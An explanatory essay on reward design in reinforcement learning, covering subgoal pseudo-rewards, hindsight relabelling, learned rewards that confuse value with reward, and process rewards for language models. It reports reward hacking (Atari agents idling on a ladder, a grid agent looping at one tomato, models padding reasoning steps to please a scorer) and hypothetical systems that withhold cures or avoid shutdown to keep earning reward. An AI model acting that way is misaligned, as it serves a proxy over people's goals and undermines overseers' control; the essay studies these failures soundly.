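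His main example is a taxi on a five-by-five grid that has to fetch a passenger and deliver her somewhere else. The taxi gets a reward of −1 for every action and 20 for the delivery. Suppose it is one square from the passenger, who wants to go to a place seven squares further on. Fetching her takes two actions, a move and a pickup, so its value is −2. Delivering her takes eight actions, seven moves and a drop-off, and earns 20, so its value is 12. The value of the whole task is −2 + 12 = 10. On the milk errand, adding up the values of the steps counted the same carton several times. MAXQ avoids this because the value of a subtask includes only the reward the agent earns while carrying it out, so the value of fetching the passenger includes none of the 20.

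This sum excludes the pseudo-reward. *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2016) explains that the learning algorithm keeps two value estimates for each subtask, one that includes the pseudo-reward and guides how the agent carries out the subtask, and one that omits it and estimates the reward the subtask actually earns. Having the passenger on board counts as success within the taxi's subtask of fetching her, but not as a gain at the levels above.

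Problems arise when a subtask can end in more than one place. Dietterich imagines a robot that has to reach a goal in the room to the right of its own, which has two exits. Each move carries a penalty of 1. The designer defines a subtask, "leave the room", that ends at either exit with a pseudo-reward of 0. The upper exit is two moves from the goal and the lower one is six. Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower exit and four from the upper one.

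| | Moves to leave the room | Moves from there to the goal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower door | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Upper door | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Only the moves in the first column count in the subtask, so the robot learns to take the lower door and makes two more moves than it needs to.

Dietterich calls the resulting policy recursively optimal, meaning that the agent carries out each subtask in the best way for that subtask, given how it carries out the smaller subtasks within it. A hierarchically optimal policy earns the most reward of any policy that the designer's division into subtasks allows. In the example, always using the upper door is hierarchically optimal but not recursively optimal, because from some squares the robot has to pass up the nearer door. Even a hierarchically optimal policy may earn less reward than the best possible policy, which the designer's subtasks may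 rule out.

The designer can repair the example by setting the pseudo-rewards to −2 at the upper exit and −6 at the lower one. Leaving by the upper door is then worth −4 − 2 = −6 and by the lower door −2 − 6 = −8, so the upper door is better for the subtask as well as for the whole journey. These pseudo-rewards are the optimal values of the two exits, and like the ideal potential in shaping, they aren't known until the task is solved. Dean and Lin's algorithm starts with guesses, solves the task, corrects the guesses and repeats. They proved that it arrives at a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich notes that it isn't always faster than solving the task without subtasks. In his own experiments, he gave the intended endings a pseudo-reward of 0 and the others a large penalty, such as −100. He also observes that the problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state, so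 a designer could define a separate subtask for each door and let the level above choose between them.

One reason to accept recursive optimality is that a subtask that ignores what comes next can be reused in many places. The taxi uses the same skill to drive to a passenger and to drive to her destination, and it can ignore whether she is on board while it drives. Dietterich found that his method learned much faster than ordinary Q-learning when subtasks could leave out such details. When subtasks couldn't leave them out, it performed about as well as an earlier hierarchical method, or worse.

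The higher level can correct a subtask only if it has something better to choose. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the designer counts the right-hand room's subtask as successful when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot walks out. The left-hand room's subtask then sends it back, and the cycle repeats forever. The higher level has only these two subtasks, so learning at that level cannot end the loop. Counting only the goal as success in the right-hand room solves the problem, but Dietterich warns that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

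### Leaving a subgoal unfinished

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced a general way to describe such skills, which they called options. An option has a set of states where the agent can begin it, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. An option for opening a door, for example, is available when there is a door, directs the hand to the knob and stops once the door is open. The agent chooses between options just as it chooses between single actions.

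To train an option, a designer assigns a value to each state where it can stop. In one example, an agent learned to walk to the hallways connecting four rooms. For each hallway option, the target hallway was worth 1, and the room's other hallway and everything else outside the room were worth 0. Although the agent moved at random and the task itself had no goal, its estimates steadily approached the correct values. In another experiment, agents that already had these options reached a goal much sooner than agents that had only single steps, even on the first run. When the goal was inside a room, however, an agent that could use only the hallway options did worst in the long term, because it reached the goal only by chance on its way from one hallway to another.

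An agent that always completes the option it has chosen may also take unnecessary detours. Sutton and colleagues show how to avoid some of these. At every step, the agent compares the value of continuing with the option to the value of choosing again, and drops the option if continuing is worth less. They prove that, if those values are correct, this rule never makes the agent worse off, and makes it better off from any state where it has some chance of dropping an option.

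They illustrate the theorem with an agent that has to cross an open space as quickly as possible, using seven options that each lead to a landmark. The agent took 600 steps when it went all the way to each landmark on its route, and 474 when it could drop an option early and cut the corners. The shortest possible route took 425 steps, so interruption removed 126 of the 175 unnecessary steps. It required almost no extra computation.

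Reaching an option's subgoal thus counts as success while the agent is learning the option, but afterwards the agent pursues the subgoal only as long as doing so serves the task. The driver who puts his keys away when he hears that the chocolate is gone does the same. The method depends on good estimates of value for the whole task, and the agent can switch only to options it has. It wouldn't help a robot whose only option for leaving the room always took the nearest door.

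### Learning from a failed run

Even with subgoals, an agent may fail at a task thousands of times before its first success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn from those failures by treating a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent did achieve. The researchers used this method to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide, and pick up and place objects, with a reward that indicated only whether the arm had completed the task.

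Suppose someone asks a robot arm to push a puck to spot A, but the puck stops at spot B. The agent stores each step of the run as a record of the state, action, goal, next state and reward. Every record gives A as the goal and 0 as the reward. During training, the agent draws a record from memory and picks a state it reached later in the same run, such as the puck being at B. It then replaces A with B in the record and, as *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) describes, recalculates the reward. If the reward for reaching the goal is 1, the step that brought the puck to B now has a reward of 1, and the earlier steps still have 0. The agent learns from the altered record as if the person had asked for B.

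The agent also keeps learning from the unaltered records, so the same run counts as a failure at A and a success at B. *ACDER* (2020) lists the ways Andrychowicz and colleagues tried to choose the substitute goal, including the final state of the run, a later state, any state in the run, and a random one. Choosing a later state worked best, with four or eight substitutes for each original goal. With four substitutes, 80 per cent of the records the agent learns from have a substitute goal.

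This doesn't teach the arm to prefer B, because the goal is one of the inputs to its policy, as *Hindsight Task Relabelling* (2021) explains. The agent estimates the value of an action for a given state and goal. The altered record raises its estimate for that push when the goal is B, and the unaltered record still shows that the push failed when the goal was A. A flat bonus for reaching B would raise the value of the push whatever the person had asked for. Pushing a puck to B still helps the arm learn to push one to A, since a neural network applies what it learns about one goal to similar goals. *Hindsight Task Relabelling* adds that the substitute goals get harder without anyone planning it. At first they are places that an agent moving at random can reach, and as the agent improves they come closer to the goals people want.

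Andrychowicz and colleagues found that the arm's training depended on relabelling, and the policies they trained in simulation also worked on a physical robot. The learning algorithm treats the subgoal as success only while updating the agent's estimates. After training, the robot's user sets the goal, and the arm succeeds only if it reaches that goal.

Relabelling still can't get the agent to places it never visits. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) points out that the chance of reaching a goal by random exploration falls exponentially with the goal's distance from the start. An agent with a very distant goal may therefore learn only from its failures. Relabelling also helps little if the arm never touches the puck, because the only "achievement" is that the puck stayed where it was.

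Relabelling can also mislead the agent when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose an agent must roll whatever number someone asks for with a fair die, and people ask for each number equally often. Each relabelled record replaces the requested number with the one that came up, so it always shows a success. If there are four relabelled records for each original, four-fifths of the records for "roll a four" are relabelled successes, and one in six of the rest are successes by chance. The agent would estimate its chance of success at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1/6, or about 83 per cent, when the true chance is about 17 per cent. Relabelling is safer for a puck on a table, which is much more predictable than a die.

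### Rewards for an agent with little time to learn

In all these methods, someone has defined the real task, and its reward decides what counts in the end. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, separated the two. They distinguish fitness, the score by which a designer judges an agent's whole life, from reward, which is what the agent learns from. The optimal reward function for a given agent is the one that produces the highest average fitness across the environments the agent might find itself in:

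r* = the r that maximizes the average of F(h)

Here h is the agent's history as it learns from the reward r in one of the environments, and F(h) is the fitness of that history. An agent with a limited lifetime may do better with a reward other than fitness, although a Q-learner rewarded with fitness would settle on the best policy if it could learn forever.

They tested this in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Barriers with gaps in them divided the world into four areas. An agent that ate was not hungry for one step, and each such step added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. After a drink, the agent had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The corners containing food and water differed between worlds, so each agent had to learn where to find them during its life of 75,000 steps.

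Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave these rewards at each step:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

An agent with this reward function was hungry almost all the time, and while hungry it lost an extra 0.04 for every step it was also thirsty. It achieved higher fitness than any agent whose rewards depended only on hunger. Every reward function that beat the best hunger-only one included a penalty for thirst. This is probably because the agent learns from the penalty at once that drinking helps. Without it, the agent has to learn that water is useful from meals that come many steps later.

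This reward isn't cancelled out later, as it would be with potential-based shaping, so the best policy isn't guaranteed to stay the same. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked sharply at 0.04. Some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time, but they made drinking so rewarding that the agent didn't eat enough. Only the search over reward functions kept the reward for drinking in proportion to how much drinking helped the agent eat.

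Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, apply the same idea to agents with limited abilities. They argue that a designer should choose an agent's internal goals by how well they serve the designer's own. A designer can therefore have a good reason to make an agent value a subgoal for its own sake, though *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* said a programmer never has one. But this reason applies to agents that can't work out the subgoal's usefulness quickly enough themselves, while Yudkowsky had in mind a system that could understand why the subgoal mattered.

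The experiment also suggests rewarding subgoals that are necessary in every world. The agent always needed water, so it helped to lower the reward when the agent was thirsty. The agent had to learn where the water was, because its location varied.

### Evolved desires for food and play

Singh and colleagues compare their search to evolution. An animal eats because it's hungry, without calculating how many offspring the meal will bring. Food is rewarding because animals that liked to eat left more descendants. They think play and exploration probably became enjoyable in the same way. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that organisms must have evolved their own preferences, since nature doesn't give them a reward function.

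A second experiment by Singh and colleagues produced something like play. Two closed boxes held food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalized a hungry agent 0.01 per step while a box was half open and 0.05 at other times. Agents with this reward learned to open boxes during the first half of their lives, when doing so couldn't add to their fitness. When the food arrived, they immediately began eating at nearly their full rate, while agents rewarded only for eating still had to learn how to get food from the boxes.

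In both experiments, the researchers tried every candidate reward in turn and decided what counted as fitness. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), nobody ranks the agents. Each agent inherits a reward function from its parent and uses it to learn, and its age and energy determine whether it reproduces or dies. Rewards that help the population grow are expected to spread.

Other researchers adjust a single reward function gradually instead of testing thousands. *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards* (2022) lists several such methods, including one that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the rewards most improves results. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) also lets the reward depend on everything that has happened to the agent so far. Such a reward can favour opening boxes while the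 agent is still learning how they work and stop favouring it once the agent knows.

With the simpler rewards of Singh and colleagues, an agent treats a means as rewarding for its whole life, and only the selection of reward functions across many lives can correct this. The agent's reward function was the best one for worlds in which eating required water. If thirst no longer prevented the agent from eating, it would still lose 0.04 in reward for each thirsty step, so it would still have reason to walk to the water.

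## How does a reward learned from people come to treat means as ends?

An AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream can't tell whether she likes the taste or is thinking of her health. If it learns its reward function from such choices, it may learn to reward eating vegetables when it should reward being healthy. In the bicycle experiment, the designers rewarded a means on purpose, whereas here nobody decided to reward one.

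Many choices involve this kind of foresight. Marklund and colleagues mention a buyer whose choice between two cars depends on how well she expects each to age. An observer who took her choice to show how much she enjoys each car today would misread it.

Systems that learn a reward from people often use comparisons. A person watches pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair, and a learning algorithm looks for a reward function that would explain her choices. The agent then trains on this learned reward, a proxy for the person's true reward. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

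### Reward mixed with value

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value when it is a weighted average of the two:

proxy reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The weight β, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the degree of conflation. When β is 1, the proxy consists of value alone. The proxy may also differ from this average by a change of scale or an added constant, because neither affects which policy is best.

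Even a small β can do harm. Under conflation, the agent receives a share of a state's value on every step it spends there, and this reward is never subtracted later, as the bonus is in potential-based shaping. So although value is high in states that lead to the goal, an agent rewarded partly for value may not work through a task as a person would.

### A goal that takes a hundred steps to reach again

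Marklund and colleagues show how much this matters with a three-state task. The common state has a true reward of 0, the instrumental goal has a reward of −1, and the terminal goal has a large reward, M. The agent can move or stay. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. Moving from the instrumental goal always leads to the terminal goal. The agent can't stay at the terminal goal and always returns from there to the common state.

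The task never ends, so Marklund and colleagues rank policies by their average reward per step. Suppose ε = 0.01 and M = 100. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, then one step at each goal. Each cycle therefore averages 102 steps and yields a total reward of 100 − 1 = 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest average any policy can achieve. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal once it gets there averages −1 per step, the lowest possible.

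Suppose the proxy assigns the correct rewards to the common state and the terminal goal, but gives the instrumental goal a reward of M/20, or 5, instead of −1. A lap then earns 105, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step.

| Average reward per step | Always moving | Staying at the instrumental goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True reward | 0.97 | −1 |
| Proxy reward | 1.03 | 5 |

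An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore adopts the worst possible policy. The proxy reward for a visit to the terminal goal is still 20 times that for a step at the instrumental goal, but the agent can spend nearly all its time at the instrumental goal and at most 1 per cent at the terminal goal.

The proxy in this example conflates reward and value only slightly. Measured from the common state, the terminal goal has a value of 99.0 and the instrumental goal has a value of 97.1. The instrumental goal's value is high because an agent already there avoids an average wait of 100 steps, each worth 0.97. Because this value is so large, a β of about 0.06 is enough to raise the goal's reward from −1 to 5. With β just over 0.02, the proxy reward for the instrumental goal is about 1, and the agent would already prefer to stay there.

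Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalizes this example. However small the degree of conflation β, the best policy under the proxy is the worst under the true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. Their proof uses an ε below β/3 and an M above 9/β². When β is 0.06, that bound on M is 2,500, although the example shows that 100 can be enough. Because M and ε can depend on β, the theorem shows that no degree of conflation is safe in every task of this form. In a particular task, a small enough degree may still be harmless, as any β below 0.02 is in the example.

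### Judging a clip by where it leads

The theorem takes a conflated proxy as given, but Marklund and colleagues also show how a common learning method can produce one. Designers who use this method, which Christiano and colleagues popularized in 2017, assume that people compare clips by their partial return, the total reward within each clip. Under this assumption, a person is more likely to pick the clip with the higher total when the difference is larger. She picks each clip half the time if the totals are equal, and the better one about 88 per cent of the time if they differ by 2.

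A person who knows the task will probably also consider what is likely to happen after the clip ends. Marklund and colleagues therefore model her as adding the value of the clip's last state to the rewards before it, a sum called the bootstrapped return.

Their second theorem covers the case where the designers assume partial return but the person uses bootstrapped return. The reward the algorithm learns is then the value function, up to a constant, provided that the clips in each pair start in the same state and last one step, the comparisons link all the states together, and the algorithm has unlimited data.

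Suppose two clips start in the same state, but one ends in X and the other in Y. The starting state contributes equally to both, so how often a person picks the first clip depends on the value of X minus the value of Y. The algorithm models this frequency using the reward of X minus the reward of Y, and it can match the person's choices only if the two differences are equal. With enough overlapping pairs, the difference in reward between any two states must equal their difference in value.

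In the three-state task, suppose two clips start in the common state, and one ends at the instrumental goal while the other ends still in the common state. Their values differ by 97.1, so the person almost always picks the clip that reaches the instrumental goal. If both clips start at the instrumental goal instead, and the agent moves on in one but stays in the other, the values differ by 1.97, and the person picks the clip where the agent moves on about 88 per cent of the time.

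Her usual choice is right both times, but an agent trained on the learned reward still stays at the instrumental goal because it receives 97.1 for every step there. If it moves on, it averages only (97.1 + 99.0)/102, or about 1.9 per step. She also understands how the task works. The error comes from the designers' assumption that she judged only what the clips showed.

The third theorem proves this for any ε between 0 and 1 if M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 0.01, an M of 1.02 is enough. The terminal goal no longer needs a huge reward because the proxy now consists entirely of value.

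The assumption of unlimited data is less important than it looks. No real set of choices could reveal a difference of 97.1, because the person would pick the same clip every time. But the agent would stay even if the algorithm scored the instrumental goal only 0.02 higher than the common state, as long as the algorithm got the difference between the two goals right.

The restriction to one-step clips matters more, because with longer clips the algorithm recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues say that severe misalignment still follows, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

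Some evidence suggests that people base their feedback on how an action compares with the best one available. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Ho and others in which people often did this. An agent that interpreted such feedback as immediate reward could learn to stay in states that have no reward.

### Where the mistake is severe

Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make a task sensitive to conflation: some states have a high reward but the agent can't visit them often, and some have a high value and a reward well below average but the agent can visit them without limit. The milk errand has both, because buying the milk ends the errand, while a robot can stand in the shop indefinitely. A robot rewarded for the value of its state would earn 10 for every step it stood there and nothing more once it had the milk.

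Without these properties, the same proxy can be harmless. If moving from the common state always succeeded, a lap would take three steps and earn 105 in proxy reward, or 35 per step, so the agent would keep moving even with a reward of 5 at the instrumental goal.

The first theorem applies only to the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues leave a more general one for future work. They think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real settings, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value, but they expect people's anticipation of later rewards to influence learned rewards heavily. We therefore have to judge from examples how far the problem extends beyond small models.

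In one of their two hypothetical examples, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive compulsive disorder and learns its reward from professional therapists' choices between transcripts. Therapists often begin by asking the patient to resist a compulsion for a short time, perhaps a minute, and build up from there. The learned reward might favour these short periods of abstaining. A cured patient no longer needs the therapist, so the system could collect more reward by repeating the first exercise and never curing anyone. Marklund and colleagues concede that a well-meaning provider would notice this and fix it, but they worry that the system might then settle on another subgoal, which would need its own fix.

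In the other example, a person's terminal goal is for an AI system to shut down. If the learned reward also favoured steps towards shutting down, the system could keep collecting it only by never shutting down. This reason for staying on differs from the usual concern, which is that a system may avoid being shut down because it can achieve hardly any goal once it is off.

### A ladder and a bed of tomatoes

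In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games without giving them the score. The agents first imitated an expert's play. A neural network then learned a reward function from up to 6,800 comparisons per game between clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.

In one of the games, *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. Marklund and colleagues describe a video from the study that shows the agent climbing to the top rung and staying there. The learned reward is high while it climbs. Completing the level ends the game and any further reward, but the agent can reach the top rung any number of times.

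Something similar happened in *Private Eye*, where the agent kept moving left and right below a suspect's window instead of jumping up to catch him. Sometimes it jumped but missed. Marklund and colleagues suspect that the learned reward also favoured nearly catching him, which they treat as a separate problem.

These agents behaved as the theory predicts, but their behaviour may have had another cause. In most of Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, a program compared the clips according to the game's own score. When people made the comparisons, the researchers told them to judge only the outcome they could see. Marklund and colleagues don't report whether people or a program made the comparisons used to train the agent on the ladder. If a program made them, no human foresight was involved.

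The network could have learned to reward climbing in other ways. It only had to match judgments about whole clips, so if a clip showed both a climb and a gain in score, it could have assigned some of the reward for the gain to the climb. In some experiments, the researchers also automatically marked clips of the expert as better than the agent's early clips, even if the expert was only climbing a ladder.

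A later experiment shows more clearly that conflation doesn't require foresight. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested the standard method on a small grid where an agent has to water tomatoes by visiting them. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. A program compared pairs of full 100-step runs and usually preferred the one with more true reward. After 1,800 comparisons, the method had learned to reward every entry into a square with a tomato. The agent trained on this reward kept returning to a single tomato and ignored the rest.

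Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe this as conflating the instrumental goal of visiting a tomato with the terminal goal of visiting them all. But the comparisons covered whole runs and used true reward, so they contained no forecast of what would happen next. In many of the pairs given to the algorithm, the run that visited more tomato squares won. Those results fit both a reward for every visit and a reward for first visits only. The algorithm needed comparisons in which looping runs lost to distinguish the two. The agent's performance did fall and then recover as new comparisons came in.

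### Letting the person look ahead

If the problem is that people look ahead, designers can build that into the learning algorithm. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose an algorithm that assumes a person compares clips by their bootstrapped return, which is the reward within a clip plus the value she expects afterward. From her comparisons, it learns separate functions for the reward and the expected value. In chess, for example, a person may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The standard method may learn to reward capturing queens, while this one can attribute her preference to how good she thinks the resulting position is and keep the reward for winning.

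The reward and value functions can be separated because reward counts at every step of a clip, while value counts only at the end. If both clips in a pair end in the same state, the value cancels out, so any difference between them must come from reward.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that the method can recover the person's goals even if she is wrong about how the environment works. They assume that some reward function expresses her preferences between possible futures, and that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following from it. Then, if a reward function and a value function together fit all her preferences between clips, that reward function expresses her goals.

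They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. One of them wrongly believed that the robot could go through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so she placed a high value on the other corners. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from both.

However, the method needed a lot of data. When the clips in a pair always ended in different states, it took about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is more than twice as many as Ibarz and colleagues used for a whole Atari game. Learning was even slower when the simulated people's values were larger, and faster when both clips ended in the same state.

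The method also can't fix every kind of conflation. The comparisons in the tomato experiment didn't involve looking ahead, so an algorithm that allows for looking ahead could still make the same mistake.

### Scoring moves instead of places

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) start from a different account of how people compare clips. They argue that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done. Suppose every step towards a goal costs 1, and two clips each show two steps. In the first, the agent takes the best route. In the second, it goes the wrong way and ends up 4 points worse off than if it had acted optimally. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but most people would prefer the first.

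The regret for a single action is the negative of its advantage. The advantage is the return an agent can expect after taking the action minus the return it can expect from the best action in the same state. The best action therefore has an advantage of 0, and any worse action has a negative advantage.

When chance doesn't affect the outcome and both clips start in the same state, regret and bootstrapped return predict the same choices. Their predictions can differ when the clips start in different states. A person who uses bootstrapped return may prefer a clip just because the agent starts close to the goal, while one who uses regret considers only how well the agent does from its starting state.

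Knox and colleagues show that if people judge by regret but the designers assume partial return, the algorithm learns advantage instead of reward. This does no harm if it learns the advantage exactly, because the best action in each state earns 0 and every mistake earns less. The same is true under potential-based shaping when the potential is the optimal value. In the three-state task, staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1.97 and moving on has 0, so an agent rewarded for advantage moves on.

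However, an algorithm learns only an approximation. Suppose its estimates for both actions at the instrumental goal are too high by 2, while its other estimates are correct. Moving on then earns 2 and staying earns 0.03, so moving on still looks much better as a single action. But the agent can collect the 2 only once per 102-step lap, an average of less than 0.02 per step, so an agent that maximizes its total reward will stay. Comparing the two actions wouldn't reveal the error, because the error raises both estimates equally.

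Knox and colleagues find that errors make this kind of difference only if the best action in some state has an estimated advantage other than 0. The effect then depends on how much reward the agent can collect by going round a loop. They recommend using the estimates directly, by taking the action with the highest estimated advantage in each state, which also removes the need to train the agent on the learned function as a reward. In the example, the agent would move on, since 2 is more than 0.03.

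They apply the same idea to chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers learn a score from people's comparisons of replies, then train the model to maximize each reply's score without counting later replies. This ignores the rest of the conversation if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage, because an advantage already takes later consequences into account.

But the advantage also includes the person's beliefs about how to reach her goal. If she wrongly thinks that a robot can leave a grid on the left and reappear on the right, she may see a high advantage in moving it into the left wall. Similarly, an assistant that learned only the advantages of Alice's meals would know that she considers vegetables the better choice, but not whether she enjoys them, so it would have no reason to look for a healthier ice cream.

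Marklund and Van Roy compare the three accounts of how people choose. They ask whether an algorithm with unlimited data would learn a reward that matches the person's goals, depending on how she judges clips and how the designers assume she does:

| How she judges clips | Designers assume partial return | Designers assume advantage | Designers assume bootstrapped return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
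| By partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| By advantage | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct | Only if her beliefs are correct |
| By bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The bootstrapped-return assumption does at least as well as either alternative in every row. But if people judge by advantage and have mistaken beliefs, none of the three assumptions recovers their goals. Knox and colleagues cite earlier work in which regret predicted real people's choices better than partial return did. That result supports the view that people look ahead, but it doesn't show whether bootstrapped return would predict their choices even better. Marklund and Van Roy's experiment used only simulated people.

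### Repairing a reward that someone wrote

An algorithm can start with a reward function that a person has written and use comparisons to learn only where it is wrong, instead of learning the whole reward from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call their version Preference-Based Reward Repair. It first trains an agent on the written reward. A person then compares the agent's runs with those of a reference policy, which may be a simple rule or an older system. The algorithm uses the person's choices to learn a correction to the reward, retrains the agent and repeats the process.

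The algorithm is designed to leave the written reward unchanged where it already ranks two runs correctly. Where the ranking is wrong, the algorithm favours lowering the reward for the less preferred run over raising the reward for the preferred one, so it is less likely to create new rewards for subgoals.

Suppose an agent has many options, and the written reward ranks A first and D second, although D is actually the best. The agent picks A, while the reference policy picks B. If a person prefers B to A, the algorithm lowers the reward for A below that of B, and the agent picks D next. This takes only one comparison. If pairs were chosen at random from 100 options, it would take 50 comparisons on average to get one that included A. But the process can stop too early. If D is better than B but C is better than both, the person's preference for D over B agrees with the written reward, so the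 algorithm leaves the reward unchanged.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the tomato grid and on simulations of pandemic lockdowns, insulin treatment and motorway traffic. By the end of training, its average performance over three runs matched or beat that of every alternative they tried on all four tasks. They didn't see it produce agents like the one that looped at a single tomato. When they removed the rules that limit corrections, the algorithm gave too much reward to whatever the reference policy did. On the insulin task, performance eventually got worse when they trained the agent on the repaired reward for longer.

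They also prove that, under certain conditions, once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. One condition is that the person compares runs by regret and never makes a mistake.

In the experiments, a program made the comparisons using the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mostly had it compare full runs, partly because people don't judge short clips by partial return. A full run leaves nothing for a person to anticipate, but it may be hard to judge. A run of the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps. The program compared thirds of these runs, which were still 1,920 steps long, while a clip in the Atari study was 25.

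## Should a language model be rewarded for good steps or only for the result?

A language model that solves a maths problem usually writes out its reasoning in steps before answering. A model working as an agent, for example to edit a video, takes a series of turns in which it uses tools and reads their output. Developers who train such models by reinforcement learning have to decide what to reward. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer or finished work, while a process reward scores each step or turn.

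A designer who rewards a robot for entering a region can check where the robot is. It's harder to check whether a reasoning step is good, so developers usually train a second model to score the steps, or use an existing one. The model in training can then earn reward for steps that score well but don't help.

### Choosing answers and training on them

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process-Based and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) were early papers that compared scoring steps with scoring answers on mathematics problems. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) cites both to support the view that scoring steps improves reasoning more. However, the step labels were expensive. For the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, people marked 800,000 steps in solutions to only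 12,000 problems.

Developers first used step scores mainly to choose between finished answers. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having a model write 1,024 answers to each problem in a standard mathematics benchmark. A single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the answer with the best step scores 62.6 per cent.

Process rewards have worked less well for training. Cheng and colleagues note that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a prominent reasoning model trained with outcome rewards, listed process rewards among their unsuccessful attempts. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds that process rewards are often better for choosing between answers to multi-step problems, but that their advantage in training is less clear and outcome rewards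 sometimes do better. One likely reason is that a model in training learns from its scores and has thousands of chances to find the scorer's mistakes, whereas a model whose answers are only being ranked gets no feedback from the scorer.

Step labels have also become cheaper. Rahman and colleagues had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step, without using human labels or known answers. The votes matched the researchers' own labels on 89 per cent of 788 steps, compared with 76 per cent for a single check.

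### How a step gets its credit

Many developers now train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a reward, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

credit = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

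Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the successful attempt gets a credit of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. With an outcome reward, every token (a small piece of text that the model writes) gets the whole attempt's credit. Training therefore makes every step of the successful attempt more likely, including any mistake the model later corrected, and makes every step of a failed attempt less likely, even if seven of its eight steps were sound.

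A process reward is meant to distinguish good steps from bad ones. Liu and colleagues point out that a step's score can represent either whether the step itself is correct or how likely the solution is to succeed from there. Developers can estimate this likelihood by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and counting how often it gets the right answer.

In terms of the milk errand, the second kind of score is a value, and Marklund and colleagues warn against treating a value as a reward. If the model receives this score as a reward at every step, the total counts the same success several times. Scores for correctness avoid that mistake but have a similar problem, because a solution can contain any number of correct steps that get it no closer to the answer.

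### Adding, averaging or taking the worst

In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is its own reward plus all later rewards, perhaps discounted. Suppose a scorer gives the four steps of one solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the last step contains an error that makes the answer wrong. Another solution has two sound steps, which score 0.8 each. The scores total 2.8 for the flawed solution and 1.6 for the sound one, so a model trained to maximize the sum would learn to prefer the flawed one.

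The model could also add steps that restate the problem or check something obvious. Each would raise the sum by about 0.9 without improving the answer. These points are not subtracted later, as they would be with a potential-based bonus.

Averaging seems to solve this, since the flawed solution averages 0.7 and the sound one 0.8. But five more easy steps at 0.9 each would lift the flawed solution's average to 0.81. If a solution is worth only as much as its weakest step, padding can't help it:

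| | Sum | Average | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flawed solution, 4 steps | 2.8 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| The same with 5 easy steps added | 7.3 | 0.81 | 0.1 |
| Sound solution, 2 steps | 1.6 | 0.80 | 0.8 |

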